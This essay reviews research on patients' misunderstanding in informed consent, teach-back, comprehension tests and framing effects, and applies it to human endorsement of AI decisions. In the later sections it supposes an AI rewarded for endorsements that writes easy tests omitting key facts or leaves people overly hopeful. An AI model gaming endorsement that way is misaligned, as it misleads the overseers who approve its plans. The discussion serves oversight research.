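People who misunderstand a trial usually don't realise it. In one of the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, Bertoli and colleagues (2007) tested 105 people in rheumatology trials in Argentina and asked them to rate their own knowledge. While 51.4% rated it as high, only 14.3% scored high on the test, 58.1% had intermediate scores and 27.6% had low ones. Only 10% understood randomisation.

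Even if every high scorer was also confident, more than 70% of the people who thought they knew a lot did not score high. The comparison is a little rough, because a patient's idea of "high" may not match the researchers' cut-off, but that mismatch is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to understanding. In *Are subjects satisfied with the informed consent process?*, Pope, Tingey and colleagues (2003) surveyed 190 people from 14 trials in heart disease, eye disease and rheumatology at a Canadian university, and 98% were satisfied. Yet fewer than half of the participants in each specialty understood the use of placebos, including only 13% of the eye patients. Because almost everyone was satisfied, satisfaction could not distinguish those who understood from those who didn't. Some participants answered years after consenting, which may have lowered their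 scores for understanding.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suggest, as a hypothesis for further study, that doctors may also overrate patients' understanding because they know how much effort they put into the explanation, because patients tell them they have understood, and because the material looks easy to someone with medical training. This seems likely enough, since a patient who wrongly believes she has understood will sincerely say so. Some patients may also keep their confusion to themselves, since 10% of the Canadian participants admitted they had been afraid to ask questions.

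Most of the Argentine patients, 83.5%, recalled having read the whole consent form, which may be part of why they felt well informed. Consent forms are not easy reading, though. García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez (2025), in *Readability of Informed Consent Forms for Medical and Surgical Clinical Procedures*, reviewed 26 studies of 13,940 forms from ordinary care and concluded that 76.3% had poor readability. (The paper gives this at one point as a share of the forms and at another as a share of the studies.)

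Researchers usually get such figures from a formula. The most common one, Flesch Reading Ease, calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Most people should be able to read a text that scores above 60. These formulas are crude. "Stent" has fewer syllables than "hospital", but far more people know what a hospital is. The formulas also work poorly in languages they weren't designed for. Turkish consent forms were rated hard by formulas designed for English, but mostly normal by formulas designed for Turkish.

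Of the forms written in English, 84% were hard to read, which is worse than the overall figure, so the problem isn't only the use of the wrong readability formula. But shorter words would not solve all of it. "You may get a placebo" is very readable, but a patient who doesn't know what a placebo is won't understand it.

### Mistakes about what the treatment is for

A patient who forgets one of nine side effects may well make the same choice she would if she remembered them all. It is much worse if she is wrong about what the treatment can achieve, because then she is accepting risks for a benefit she can't get.

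Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when doctors found it. Chemotherapy can add weeks or months of life for such patients and may relieve symptoms, but it does not cure them. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers telephoned the patients, or relatives of some who were too ill to talk. They asked how likely the patients, after talking with their doctors, had thought chemotherapy was to cure the cancer. The accurate answer was "not at all likely", but 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not give it.

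The scoring was strict, since it counted patients who answered "a little likely" or "don't know" as mistaken, along with those who refused to answer. Weeks and colleagues also acknowledge that a frightened patient may tell a stranger on the telephone that there is a chance of cure when she knows better. The true rate of misunderstanding is therefore probably lower than the headline figures. But it would have to be far lower to stop mattering, because hope of a cure can decide whether a patient accepts treatment. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which cancer patients would accept a toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, but would refuse the same treatment if it offered a substantially longer life without a chance of cure.

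Better-educated patients were not clearly more accurate. Among those with a college degree, 68% of lung cancer patients and 75% of colorectal cancer patients still answered inaccurately. Education did affect how many patients held the most extreme belief, that chemotherapy was "very likely" to cure them. Patients who had already finished their first course of chemotherapy were not significantly more accurate than the others.

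Surprisingly, patients who gave their doctors perfect scores for communication were more likely to be mistaken about a cure than those who gave the lowest range of scores. Patients rated how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things understandably, gave enough information, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. Among lung cancer patients, 74% of those who gave perfect scores were mistaken, compared with 61% of those in the lowest range. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 85% and 72%. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, the odds of an inaccurate answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that gave perfect scores.

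Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients see doctors as better communicators when the doctors are more optimistic about chemotherapy. They had no recordings of the conversations, so they couldn't check. Another possible explanation is that hopeful patients give everyone higher ratings. Either way, a hospital that used these ratings to find the doctors who explain best might well pick those whose patients were most often wrong about chemotherapy.

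The doctors probably didn't simply hide the truth, either. Weeks and colleagues cite several studies in which oncologists usually told patients that a disease was incurable. They also cite a researcher who saw cancer patients and their doctors move quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule. After discussing the news that a patient is dying, both she and her doctor can find some relief in scheduling appointments. The same research group later studied radiotherapy for incurable lung cancer. Science-Based Medicine discussed a news story about that study under the headline "Many cancer patients expect palliative care to cure".

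Heart patients make a similar mistake about stents. In a percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a cardiologist threads a thin tube into a narrowed heart artery, opens the artery, and usually leaves a small mesh tube, the stent, to hold it open. During a heart attack, this can save the patient's life. For people with stable angina (predictable chest pain during exertion), it relieves the pain but does not prevent heart attacks or deaths.

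In *Patients' and cardiologists' perceptions of the benefits of percutaneous coronary intervention*, Rothberg and colleagues (2010) surveyed 153 patients at one American hospital who had consented to an examination of their arteries and, if the cardiologist thought it appropriate, to percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI). Of these patients, 88% believed PCI would lower their risk of a heart attack. NEJM's *Patients Still Overestimate Benefits of Elective PCI* (2010) adds that 82% expected it to lower their risk of a fatal one. Almost three-quarters thought they would probably have a heart attack within five years without PCI.

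Only 68% of these patients had any angina, so nearly a third had agreed to a possible procedure whose one established benefit, relief from chest pain, was of no use to them.

Their cardiologists mostly knew better. When Rothberg and colleagues gave 27 cardiologists descriptions of imaginary patients, 63% thought the benefits of PCI were limited to relieving symptoms. But of the cardiologists who saw no benefit in two of the cases, 43% would have gone ahead anyway. So a patient who assumes her doctor would offer the procedure only if it did some good could be wrong.

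The survey was small and gave little information about what the doctors had told their patients. Little was known about how much of the misunderstanding comes from doctors' own descriptions when Goff, Mazor and colleagues (2014) set out to analyse cardiologists' conversations with patients in *How Cardiologists Present the Benefits of Percutaneous Coronary Interventions to Patients*. Chadwick (2014), in *Variation in patients’ perceptions of elective percutaneous coronary intervention*, summarised a later study in which patients again understood the benefits poorly.

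### Taking research for treatment

People in a clinical trial can misunderstand its purpose. A doctor treating a patient picks what seems best for that patient, while a researcher follows a protocol designed to answer a question, and the answer will mostly help other people. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues called the failure to see this difference the "therapeutic misconception."

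Joffe and colleagues (2001), in *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials*, surveyed American cancer patients by post soon after they joined a trial. Three-quarters knew that trials exist mainly to benefit future patients. But 74% did not recognise that their own treatment was non-standard, 70% that it was unproven, and 63% that taking part might carry extra risk. The patients seem to have learned what trials in general are for without applying it to their own treatment.

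*Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* reports much the same split among 80 prostate cancer patients who had just decided whether to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy. More than 80% knew that the trial compared two treatments and assigned them at random, but fewer than half correctly answered questions about its risks or its unproven nature.

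Some of the providers who explained trials to patients were confused too. Only 28 of the 61 providers whom Joffe and colleagues surveyed recognised benefit to future patients as the main reason for trials, a smaller share than among the patients.

A patient can also repeat the right words but mean something else by them. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, one man explained that a computer would select his treatment at random, but added that staff would enter his condition and "the computer will say this will be more appropriate". He expected his severe symptoms to influence the result. He would have passed a test that asked only whether a computer selected treatments at random.

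It is hard to say how common the therapeutic misconception is, because researchers define it differently. Tam and colleagues counted people as having it if they did not realise that the treatment might not work, and found that 62.4% were free of it, so more than a third had it. Appelbaum's broader definition also includes someone who knows that a drug may fail but still believes that her doctor chose it for her.

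Some participants don't even realize they are in a study. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that only 26.3% of participants in an Ethiopian malnutrition survey understood that it was research. *Supporting recruitment into complex trials*, about a British back-pain trial, describes an interview with a patient who did not know they had agreed to take part.

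### Whether the tests only measure memory

In 13 of the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, participants had to answer from memory. This is a fair criticism of the research, because a woman who carefully weighs a 2% risk of infection in March has made an informed choice even if she cannot recall the number in June.

People tested straight away sometimes do well, but they can also score poorly before they have had much time to forget. In a South African vaccine trial, researchers questioned parents within an hour of the consent conversation, and only 65.1% knew that taking part was voluntary and 51.3% understood the benefits. Tam and colleagues compared studies that tested people early with studies that tested them late, and found lower scores with later testing on only two of thirteen items, confidentiality and the ability to name a risk. The comparison is weak because it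 involves different people in different trials, but it provides no evidence that forgetting explains most of the errors.

Question format can also raise scores. Participants who answered in their own words did worse on the purpose of the study, voluntariness and the right to withdraw than those who picked from a list. A list contains the right answer, which a person with only a vague idea can often recognize.

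Ponzio and colleagues ran the one study that did not rely on memory. They gave 60 people in Italy a consent form for a multiple sclerosis trial and let them look up the answers. The share of correct answers about the trial's benefits ranged from about 35% to 96.6%, depending on whether people found the relevant passage. For the risks, it ranged from 6.9% to 100%.

This gives both sides a little support. People who found the right passage nearly always understood it, so the low scores in other studies don't mean that the facts are beyond most patients. But people who couldn't find it did badly even with the form in their hands. The form contained all the information, as a complete and accurate explanation of an AI decision would.

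Forgetting is an even poorer explanation for mistakes about purpose. If patients had forgotten what their doctors said about PCI, some should have underestimated its benefits, but they mostly overestimate them. Hope seems a more likely cause, perhaps along with the reasonable assumption that doctors do not offer serious treatments for small benefits.

### How much understanding consent needs

Another way to defend current practice is to accept the test results but deny that they matter so much. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan raised the question in a 2003 *Lancet* article, "Does informed consent to research require comprehension?" Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich have since argued that consent can be valid even when a participant has not understood everything researchers ought to tell her.

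A patient may tell her surgeon that she would rather not hear the details and then sign the form, and most people would accept that she has consented. The surgeon must be willing to tell her, because otherwise he could control her decision by withholding information. But she may need to understand only that he is asking her permission, roughly what he wants to do, and that she can say no. A stricter standard that required people in randomised trials to understand randomisation would imply that about half of them should not have been enrolled, including many who joined gladly and came to no harm.

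The number of valid consents depends heavily on how many things a person has to understand at once. Suppose, as an illustration, that 70% of the participants in a trial understand each of four elements: its purpose, its risks, the role of chance and the right to withdraw. If understanding one element is unrelated to understanding the others, the share who understand all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If the same 70% understand every element and the rest understand none, the share is 70%. Real trials probably fall between these figures, because less educated participants tend to do worse on several elements together.

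Reviewers sometimes overlook the difference between understanding each component of consent and understanding all of them. Tam and colleagues, like Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, cite a 2009 review by Falagas and colleagues as showing that about 50% of participants understood all the components. Wu and colleagues list that review's results for each component, which range from 44% to 57%. If only 44% understood the right to withdraw, no more than 44% can have understood everything, and the true share was probably much smaller.

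Requiring less understanding would make many of these consents valid, but it is harder to apply when patients are mistaken about the purpose of what they agree to. The back-pain patient who did not know they were joining a trial had not consented to it by any standard. Someone who mistakes a trial for personal treatment is a harder case, because it is unclear whether she knows what she is agreeing to. The chemotherapy patients are harder still, because they knew that the treatment was chemotherapy and that they could refuse it. If nobody misled them, a lenient standard would probably count their consent as valid. Weeks and colleagues, however, think a case can be made that patients who do not understand that chemotherapy cannot cure them have not given truly informed consent.

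A lenient standard can establish only whether the patient authorised the drugs, not whether they were a good choice. If a woman accepts months of nausea because she thinks the drugs might cure her, when they offer only a few more weeks of life, she has not judged whether those weeks are worth the nausea.

### What this predicts for an endorsement standard

People who endorse an AI decision will probably often feel well informed while misunderstanding its purpose. Asking them whether they understood would reveal little, because most would sincerely say yes.

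Suppose an AI recommends a new layout for a city's ambulance stations. It explains truthfully that the plan closes two stations, opens one, saves money and keeps average response times about the same. The official who has to endorse the plan can name the stations and the savings, but she also assumes that ambulances will reach patients faster, because she expects that to be the purpose of a new layout. She is in much the same position as the stent patients were. She has most of the details right, but her endorsement is not a judgment on the plan the AI proposed.

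The medical results might exaggerate the danger, because cancer patients fear dying and have strong reasons to hope, unlike an official reading about ambulance stations. Developers could also choose endorsers with relevant training and give them more time than a clinic can. Repeated explanation does seem to help. *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial* found that participants who at first had little grasp of randomisation and placebos could describe them more accurately after further sessions.

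However, the facts that patients get wrong are mostly simple. A coin toss is enough to explain randomisation, and patients need no medical knowledge to understand "this will not cure you". AI decisions that people can't judge unaided may rest on much less familiar concepts. Training is only a partial answer, because many of the professionals in the cancer trials were also wrong about what trials are for.

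The cancer patients' ratings of their oncologists suggest a further problem with training AI systems on human ratings. If people judge an AI's explanations as these patients judged their doctors', a developer who rewards the AI for clarity or helpfulness would also be rewarding it for leaving people too hopeful. The medical evidence is only a correlation, and people may not respond to an AI as they do to an oncologist. But if they do, the ratings would keep going up, so a developer who relied on them would have no warning of the problem.

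## Testing understanding before accepting the answer

A surgeon can find out what a patient has understood by asking her to explain the operation back to him. Clinicians call this teach-back or repeat-back. The National Quality Forum (2005), an American organisation that sets standards for health care, urged hospitals to adopt it for informed consent. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, made a similar recommendation after finding the usual gap between how well patients thought they understood and how well they did when tested.

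### Asking the patient to explain

*The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) includes a role-played conversation about gallbladder surgery with two endings. In the ordinary ending, the surgeon asks what questions the patient has, answers them and asks for her consent. In the teach-back ending, he says he wants to make sure he explained everything well, and asks her to describe the risks, benefits and alternatives in her own words. He corrects specific errors and checks her understanding again.

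Suppose the woman with gallstones says at this point that the surgeon will take out the stones, that she might bleed or get an infection, and that her gallbladder will then work properly again. The surgeon apologises for explaining it badly and tells her that he will remove the whole gallbladder, with the stones inside it. He asks her to tell him again what will happen to it. "It's gone," she says, "and I manage without it." He waits for this answer before asking whether she wants the operation. If he had just asked for questions, she might have asked about time off work and signed, still believing that she would keep her gallbladder.

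Staff tend to think they check understanding more than they do. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff reported confirming that participants understood. The paper contrasts this with an analysis of 82 recorded consent conversations, in which different staff did not confirm understanding in nearly 83% of cases. Differing definitions of checking probably explain part of the gap. Most surveyed staff checked by asking whether participants had any questions, but people who have misunderstood something often have none. Only 35% used teach-back. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a survey of hospital residents in which 17% routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

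### Quizzes, apps and decision aids

A written test can serve the same purpose. Kesänen and colleagues (2016) tried one in a Finnish trial of 100 patients awaiting spinal surgery. All had the usual conversation with a surgeon and a nurse. Half then took a true-or-false test and received a corrected copy, and a nurse phoned them to go through it and explain whatever they still needed to know.

Software can automate this procedure. Gordon and colleagues (2017) gave American transplant candidates a tablet program about accepting a kidney from a donor with a higher risk of passing on an infection. It had five chapters with questions between them. A wrong answer brought up more information on that point, and patients had to answer correctly before they could continue. The program took them 47 minutes on average.

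Electronic consent, or eConsent, means carrying out the consent process on a screen. It may include videos, pop-up definitions and quizzes, or little more than a document and a place to sign.

Decision aids, which may be leaflets, videos or websites, are for people who have more than one reasonable option. A decision aid for bowel cancer screening would first make clear that screening is a choice, then set out the options, including no screening, with the chance of each benefit and harm. It would also help the reader work out which benefits and harms matter most to her. A decision aid doesn't have to include a test, but researchers often test the people who use one.

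### How much understanding improves

Fifty-two controlled studies from 2008 to 2018 tested 60 methods of improving patients' understanding against ordinary consent for medical and surgical procedures. The more a method required patients to respond, the more often it worked.

| Method added to or replacing ordinary consent | Methods tested | Significantly improved comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Written material | 14 | 6 (43%) |
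| Video, pictures, models or recordings | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| Several of these combined | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| Interactive digital programs | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| Conversation with a test and feedback, or teach-back | 3 | 3 (100%) |

These percentages give the share of methods that produced a statistically significant improvement, however small, and don't measure effect size. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of patients, so the percentages can include trivial benefits detected in large trials and omit useful ones that went undetected in small trials.

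The largest of the three trials in the bottom row, Fink and colleagues' *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), studied 575 patients at seven American veterans' hospitals. When a patient was ready to sign, the consent software prompted the doctor to question the patient on the key facts and explain again where necessary. Patients questioned this way scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for the others. The difference is less than one correct answer on a test of about 25 questions.

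Armstrong and colleagues (2010) used a video to explain skin biopsies and found a difference of about seven percentage points, more than twice the gain from repeat-back. But they had only 84 patients and the difference was not significant, so the table counts their video as a failure.

The other two trials in the bottom row found larger benefits. The Finnish patients who received feedback scored 21.6 out of 27 when they came in for surgery, compared with 15.4 for the others, and the gap was almost as wide six months later. Some of this gap may be memory of the answers, if the later tests repeated questions the patients had already seen corrected. Bennett and colleagues (2009) required patients to repeat 12 points to the doctor without error before they could consent to a spinal injection. These patients averaged 7.4 out of 10 on a questionnaire, compared with 5.5 after ordinary consent. But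 another group who only looked at diagrams of the same 12 points averaged 7.3.

So it is not clear that teach-back works better than good visuals. The largest of the 52 studies, a trial of 843 French patients by Lattuca and colleagues (2018), tested a five-minute animated video shown before an examination of the heart arteries. Patients only had to watch it, and those who did scored 11.8 out of 16, against 9.5 for the others, a much larger gain than in the veterans' hospitals. The ranking also changes for consent to research, where tests with feedback significantly improved understanding in 33% of cases and longer discussions did so in 50%.

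The quality of the evidence is another problem. Of the 52 studies, 44% had a high risk of bias and none had a low risk. Often the people giving the explanation or marking the answers knew which group each patient was in, and a researcher who hopes that teach-back works may mark a vague answer generously.

Most of the studies also concentrated on risks: 85% tested whether patients understood them, while only 35% tested understanding of benefits and 31% of alternatives. Eleven of the 52 tested all three along with general knowledge of the procedure, slightly better than the 6 of 44 in the earlier research covered by *Interventions to improve patient comprehension in informed consent* (2011). Hospitals have a legal reason to care most about risks, but a patient who can list the risks of surgery without knowing that physiotherapy was an option has not understood the choice.

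The evidence on eConsent is mixed. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (2023) identified ten studies that compared it with paper consent and tested understanding thoroughly. In six, eConsent users understood at least some points significantly better, and the other four found no significant difference. The paper concludes that eConsent users understood trials better, which is a generous reading of those results. Its authors included employees of AstraZeneca, a drug company, and Signant Health, which sells software for clinical trials. In one of the four studies that found no significant difference, Simon and colleagues (2021) reported that eConsent users were less confident that they had understood. That might be an improvement, since people who consent often overestimate their understanding.

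The evidence for decision aids is much stronger. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), from Cochrane, which reviews medical research, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge scores by 11.9 points out of 100. The 2017 edition put the gain at 13.3 points from about half as many trials, so the estimate is fairly stable.

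People who used a decision aid were also 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values, though the evidence for this is less certain. They did not regret their decisions any less. Using the aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half.

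The finding about choices is about whether the option matched what the person said she wanted. It is good evidence that decision aids improve authorisation, but it does not show that people who used them chose treatments that worked better.

### How good the tests are

All these results depend on the comprehension tests, and many of the tests are poor. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) examined 148 studies of consent to research for evidence that each test was reliable, meaning it gave consistent results, and valid, meaning it measured understanding rather than something else. Only three tests had high-quality evidence. The most popular test, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), had relatively weak evidence.

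People taking the QuIC mark each of 20 statements about their trial "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", then rate their own understanding of 14 topics. *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults* used questionnaires based on it in three European countries and found average scores above 80%. But people did badly on some negatively worded statements and on some where the right answer was "disagree".

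A participant may wrongly agree that researchers have already proved the new drug is the best one because she believes it, because she is reading quickly, or because she tends to agree with official-looking statements. A single question can't separate these explanations. Researchers could give half the participants the opposite statement, that nobody has yet proved the drug is the best. If most people agree with whichever version they see, the question is measuring their tendency to agree.

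Open questions avoid some of this, because people can't guess when they have to explain something in their own words. The Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire, one of the three tests that did well, includes seven questions that people answer aloud. Someone then has to mark the answers, which takes longer and introduces the marker's judgment.

Faisal and colleagues also found that only 12 of the 148 studies tested people's understanding before they consented. A hospital can learn from a later test that its explanations are failing, but by then it is too late to help a patient who has already signed.

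### Setting a pass mark

If a patient's consent depends on a test, someone has to decide what score is enough. In *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on what counts as informed, and researchers often choose their own threshold.

*A targeted decision aid for the elderly* assessed whether older people were ready to decide about bowel cancer screening. The threshold for adequate knowledge was 10 correct answers out of 15 true-or-false questions. Only 4% reached it before using the decision aid, and 52% did afterwards. People also had to be clear about their own values, and 41% met both conditions.

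Someone who guessed the answer to every question would get at least 10 right about 15% of the time. Raising the mark to 12 would cut this to less than 2%, but it would also fail more people who understood the decision and slipped on a few details. Retests make guessing easier. With three attempts at the original mark, a guesser's chance of passing at least once is about 39%. (The 4% who passed beforehand is well below 15%, so people were not simply guessing. They may have left questions blank, or held firm beliefs that were wrong.)

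A total score also gives every question equal weight. At least 70% of the participants already knew the answers to five of the 15 questions, including that screening is a choice. Anyone who knew all five could pass by answering only five of the other ten correctly, even if they were wrong about the main harm of screening. A better rule would require correct answers to a few essential questions and allow some mistakes on the rest. Someone would then have to defend the choice of essential questions, which is much the same problem as deciding which risks are material.

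A failed test should usually lead to another explanation rather than a refusal to treat, although repeated failure may raise doubts about the patient's capacity. The tablet program for transplant candidates took this approach, requiring them to answer its questions correctly before they could finish. But doing so did not mean that they had learned the subject, since they averaged only 20.7 out of 31 on the test that followed, compared with 13.9 for patients who had not used the program.

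### Correct answers to an incomplete explanation

Even a perfect score on a comprehension test shows only that the patient understood what she heard. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, the researchers checked their test by asking students, research staff and physicians whether it covered all the relevant topics in the consent form. This is a sensible way to check that the test matches the form, but it would not reveal anything the form had left out.

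A patient can pass a test of understanding and still lack important information that the doctor left out. Nadine Montgomery could have accurately repeated everything her doctor told her about the birth without knowing about the risk of shoulder dystocia, and Neil McCulloch could have passed a test on his treatment without hearing that other cardiologists would have given him ibuprofen.

Teach-back can replace a patient's true belief with a false one. Some of the cardiologists in the American stent survey thought the procedure did more than relieve symptoms. Suppose one of them asks a patient with stable angina to explain what the stent is for, and she says it will ease her chest pain but won't prevent a heart attack. He would tell her she was wrong, she would repeat his explanation, and he would record that she had understood.

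### Who should write the test for an AI decision

An endorsement standard would probably work better if people had to show that they understood a decision before they could approve it. The medical trials suggest real but often modest gains. A test would also find some errors that asking "Do you understand?" would miss, such as the official's belief that the new layout of ambulance stations would bring ambulances to patients faster. Someone would have to think of asking her what would happen to average response times, but if she then answered wrongly, the AI could correct her before she decided.

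The AI is well placed to write the test, because it knows the most about the plan and may have seen thousands of people misunderstand similar ones. It also has the most to gain from an easy test. If developers reward it for endorsements, and people must pass the test before they can endorse a plan, then developers are rewarding it for writing questions that people can answer without noticing what is wrong with the plan. The questions could all be fair and accurate, and cover which stations will close and how much money the city will save, but leave out response times.

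The explainer shouldn't write the test alone or see the questions in advance. Otherwise it can prepare people for those questions, and they may know little else. Bennett's patients had recited all 12 points correctly but still missed about a quarter of the marks on the questionnaire.

The people affected should help choose the questions, because experts often misjudge what others want to know. Sprosen and colleagues cite a study of British leaflets on breast screening in which experts wanted scientific precision and detailed statistics, while the public preferred simple explanations. They also cite a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. Yet Faisal and colleagues reviewed 148 studies and found that only 20 reported involving patients, physicians or other outsiders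 in developing the test.

Human test writers would still know less than the AI, and they cannot write questions about facts nobody has told them. A second AI could help if developers rewarded it for finding questions that endorsers get wrong and whose correct answers would change their decision. It should work from the evidence behind the plan, because a test based on the first AI's explanation would miss whatever that explanation left out. Even then, the two systems might overlook the same options.

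## Presenting the choice without steering it

A patient who knows every relevant fact about an operation, and can pass a test on those facts, may still choose differently if her surgeon words them differently. "Nine in ten patients survive this" and "one in ten patients dies" describe the same operation. Presenting the same facts in different ways is called framing, and the resulting change in what people choose is called a framing effect.

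### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues ran the best-known medical experiment on framing, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 1,153 people (238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians) to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

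| | Surgery: survival wording | Surgery: mortality wording | Radiation: survival wording | Radiation: mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 90 live | 10 die | 100 live | 0 die |
| By one year | 68 alive | 32 dead | 77 alive | 23 dead |
| By five years | 34 alive | 66 dead | 22 alive | 78 dead |

The choice is hard because surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does. Amos Tversky, one of the experimenters, later reported with Daniel Kahneman in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival wording preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality wording. These figures cover about half the participants. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that overall 75% chose surgery after the survival wording and 58% after the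 mortality wording, a smaller but still large gap.

Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. *Puzzle*, a page from Statistics.com, describes what seems to be the same result, in which 84% of doctors chose surgery after one wording and 50% after the other. The page calls the doctors surgeons and doesn't name the study, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

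McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when they named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at each stage. An average number of years doesn't show that one surgical patient in ten dies almost immediately.

### A change of preference or a misreading

Tversky and Kahneman thought the mortality wording made the immediate danger of surgery seem larger. Going from 10 deaths to none feels like a bigger improvement than going from 90 survivors to 100. They took this as a failure of invariance, the principle that a person's preference shouldn't depend on how somebody describes the options.

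Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler explanation, that some readers don't realize the mortality figures are cumulative. The 32 people who have died by one year include the 10 who died during treatment. A reader who misses this adds 10, 32 and 66 and gets 108 deaths among 100 patients. Readers have no similar reason to add up the survival figures.

Macchi and Zulato first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger effect. After the survival wording, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% after the mortality wording. The wording also affected students of medicine and statistics. Some participants complained that the numbers were wrong, so in a second experiment Macchi and Zulato reworded the death figures to count only new deaths in each period: 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. This time, 73.3% chose surgery after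 the survival wording and 71.1% after the mortality wording.

A third experiment, with 430 people, used only mortality wordings. Surgery was chosen by 17.0% of those who read the cumulative figures and 68.5% of those who read the additions. About half of the cumulative group said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of the other group. Many who chose radiation after reading the cumulative figures said they chose it for its long-term results, which are worse than surgery's.

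This is good evidence that misreading caused much of the effect, at least in Milan, but it doesn't show that misreading caused all of it. Each rewritten version in the second experiment had only 45 readers, too few to rule out a remaining gap as large as the 17 points found overall in 1982. Errors in addition also can't explain why naming the treatments changed people's choices.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a patient has added up the deaths wrongly, her surgeon can find the mistake by asking how many of 100 patients are alive after five years. If she understands the figures but dreads ten deaths more than she values ninety survivals, she'll pass any comprehension test.

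### How far the effect extends

Framing effects may be unusually easy to find in decisions about surgery. *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, a review of the research, found that people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery under survival wording as under mortality wording. The effects were weaker in the better studies and in real decisions.

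Siminoff and Fetting (1989), in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied 100 patients deciding with their doctors about further treatment for breast cancer. They expected negative framing to lead patients towards more aggressive treatment, but found no significant link between framing and what patients chose. They concluded that talking in person and other features of a real decision weaken the effect. However, the doctors tended to frame outcomes similarly for every patient, so there was little variation in wording that could have revealed an effect.

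The broadest test is Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, which covers 35 studies with 16,342 participants, published up to October 2007. In 11 studies that described the same feature positively or negatively, for example as survival or mortality, the average difference in persuasiveness was close to zero (0.07 standard deviations), though the uncertainty ran from 0.23 in one direction to 0.37 in the other. Sixteen studies compared messages about the gains from doing something, such as having a screening test, with messages about the losses from not doing it, and found little or no difference in behaviour. The review concludes that framing may have "little if any consistent effect" on what health consumers do.

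The word "consistent" is important, because results varied widely between studies for reasons the reviewers couldn't explain. An average near zero can mean that wording never matters much. It can also mean that a positive wording wins people over in one case and puts them off in another. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* contains examples of both. In one study, people found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable after negative wording. In another, people who saw a picture showing only survival were *less* likely to want chemotherapy added to hormone treatment than people whose picture also showed deaths and their causes. (The second picture contained more information, so this isn't a pure test of framing.)

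The Cochrane result is reassuring for a doctor who wants a general rule about how to talk to patients. It is much less reassuring if the explainer can try several wordings for each decision and keep the best one, because then the explainer doesn't need a rule that works everywhere.

### Half the risk, or one person in a hundred

Suppose that 2% of people like a particular patient will have a stroke in the next ten years, and that a drug reduces this to 1%. Her doctor can say that the drug halves her risk, which is the relative reduction (1 percentage point divided by the original 2%). He can also say that it lowers her risk by 1 percentage point, which is the absolute reduction. Or he can say that 100 people like her would have to take the drug for ten years for one of them to avoid a stroke. Doctors call this figure of 100 the number needed to treat, and calculate it by dividing 1 by the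 absolute reduction (1 ÷ 0.01).

All three are true, but "half" says nothing about how common the stroke was to begin with.

| Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | People treated for one to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 50% | 4 points | 25 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 point | 100 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01 points | 10,000 |

The first row comes from I.M. Matters (2008), an American College of Physicians publication, in which the researcher Dr. Sheridan calls relative risk reduction "persuasive". *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making* cites a study that shows this effect. When patients chose between two equally effective drugs, 57% picked the one whose benefit the researchers had stated in relative terms, and 15% picked the one whose benefit they had stated in absolute terms.

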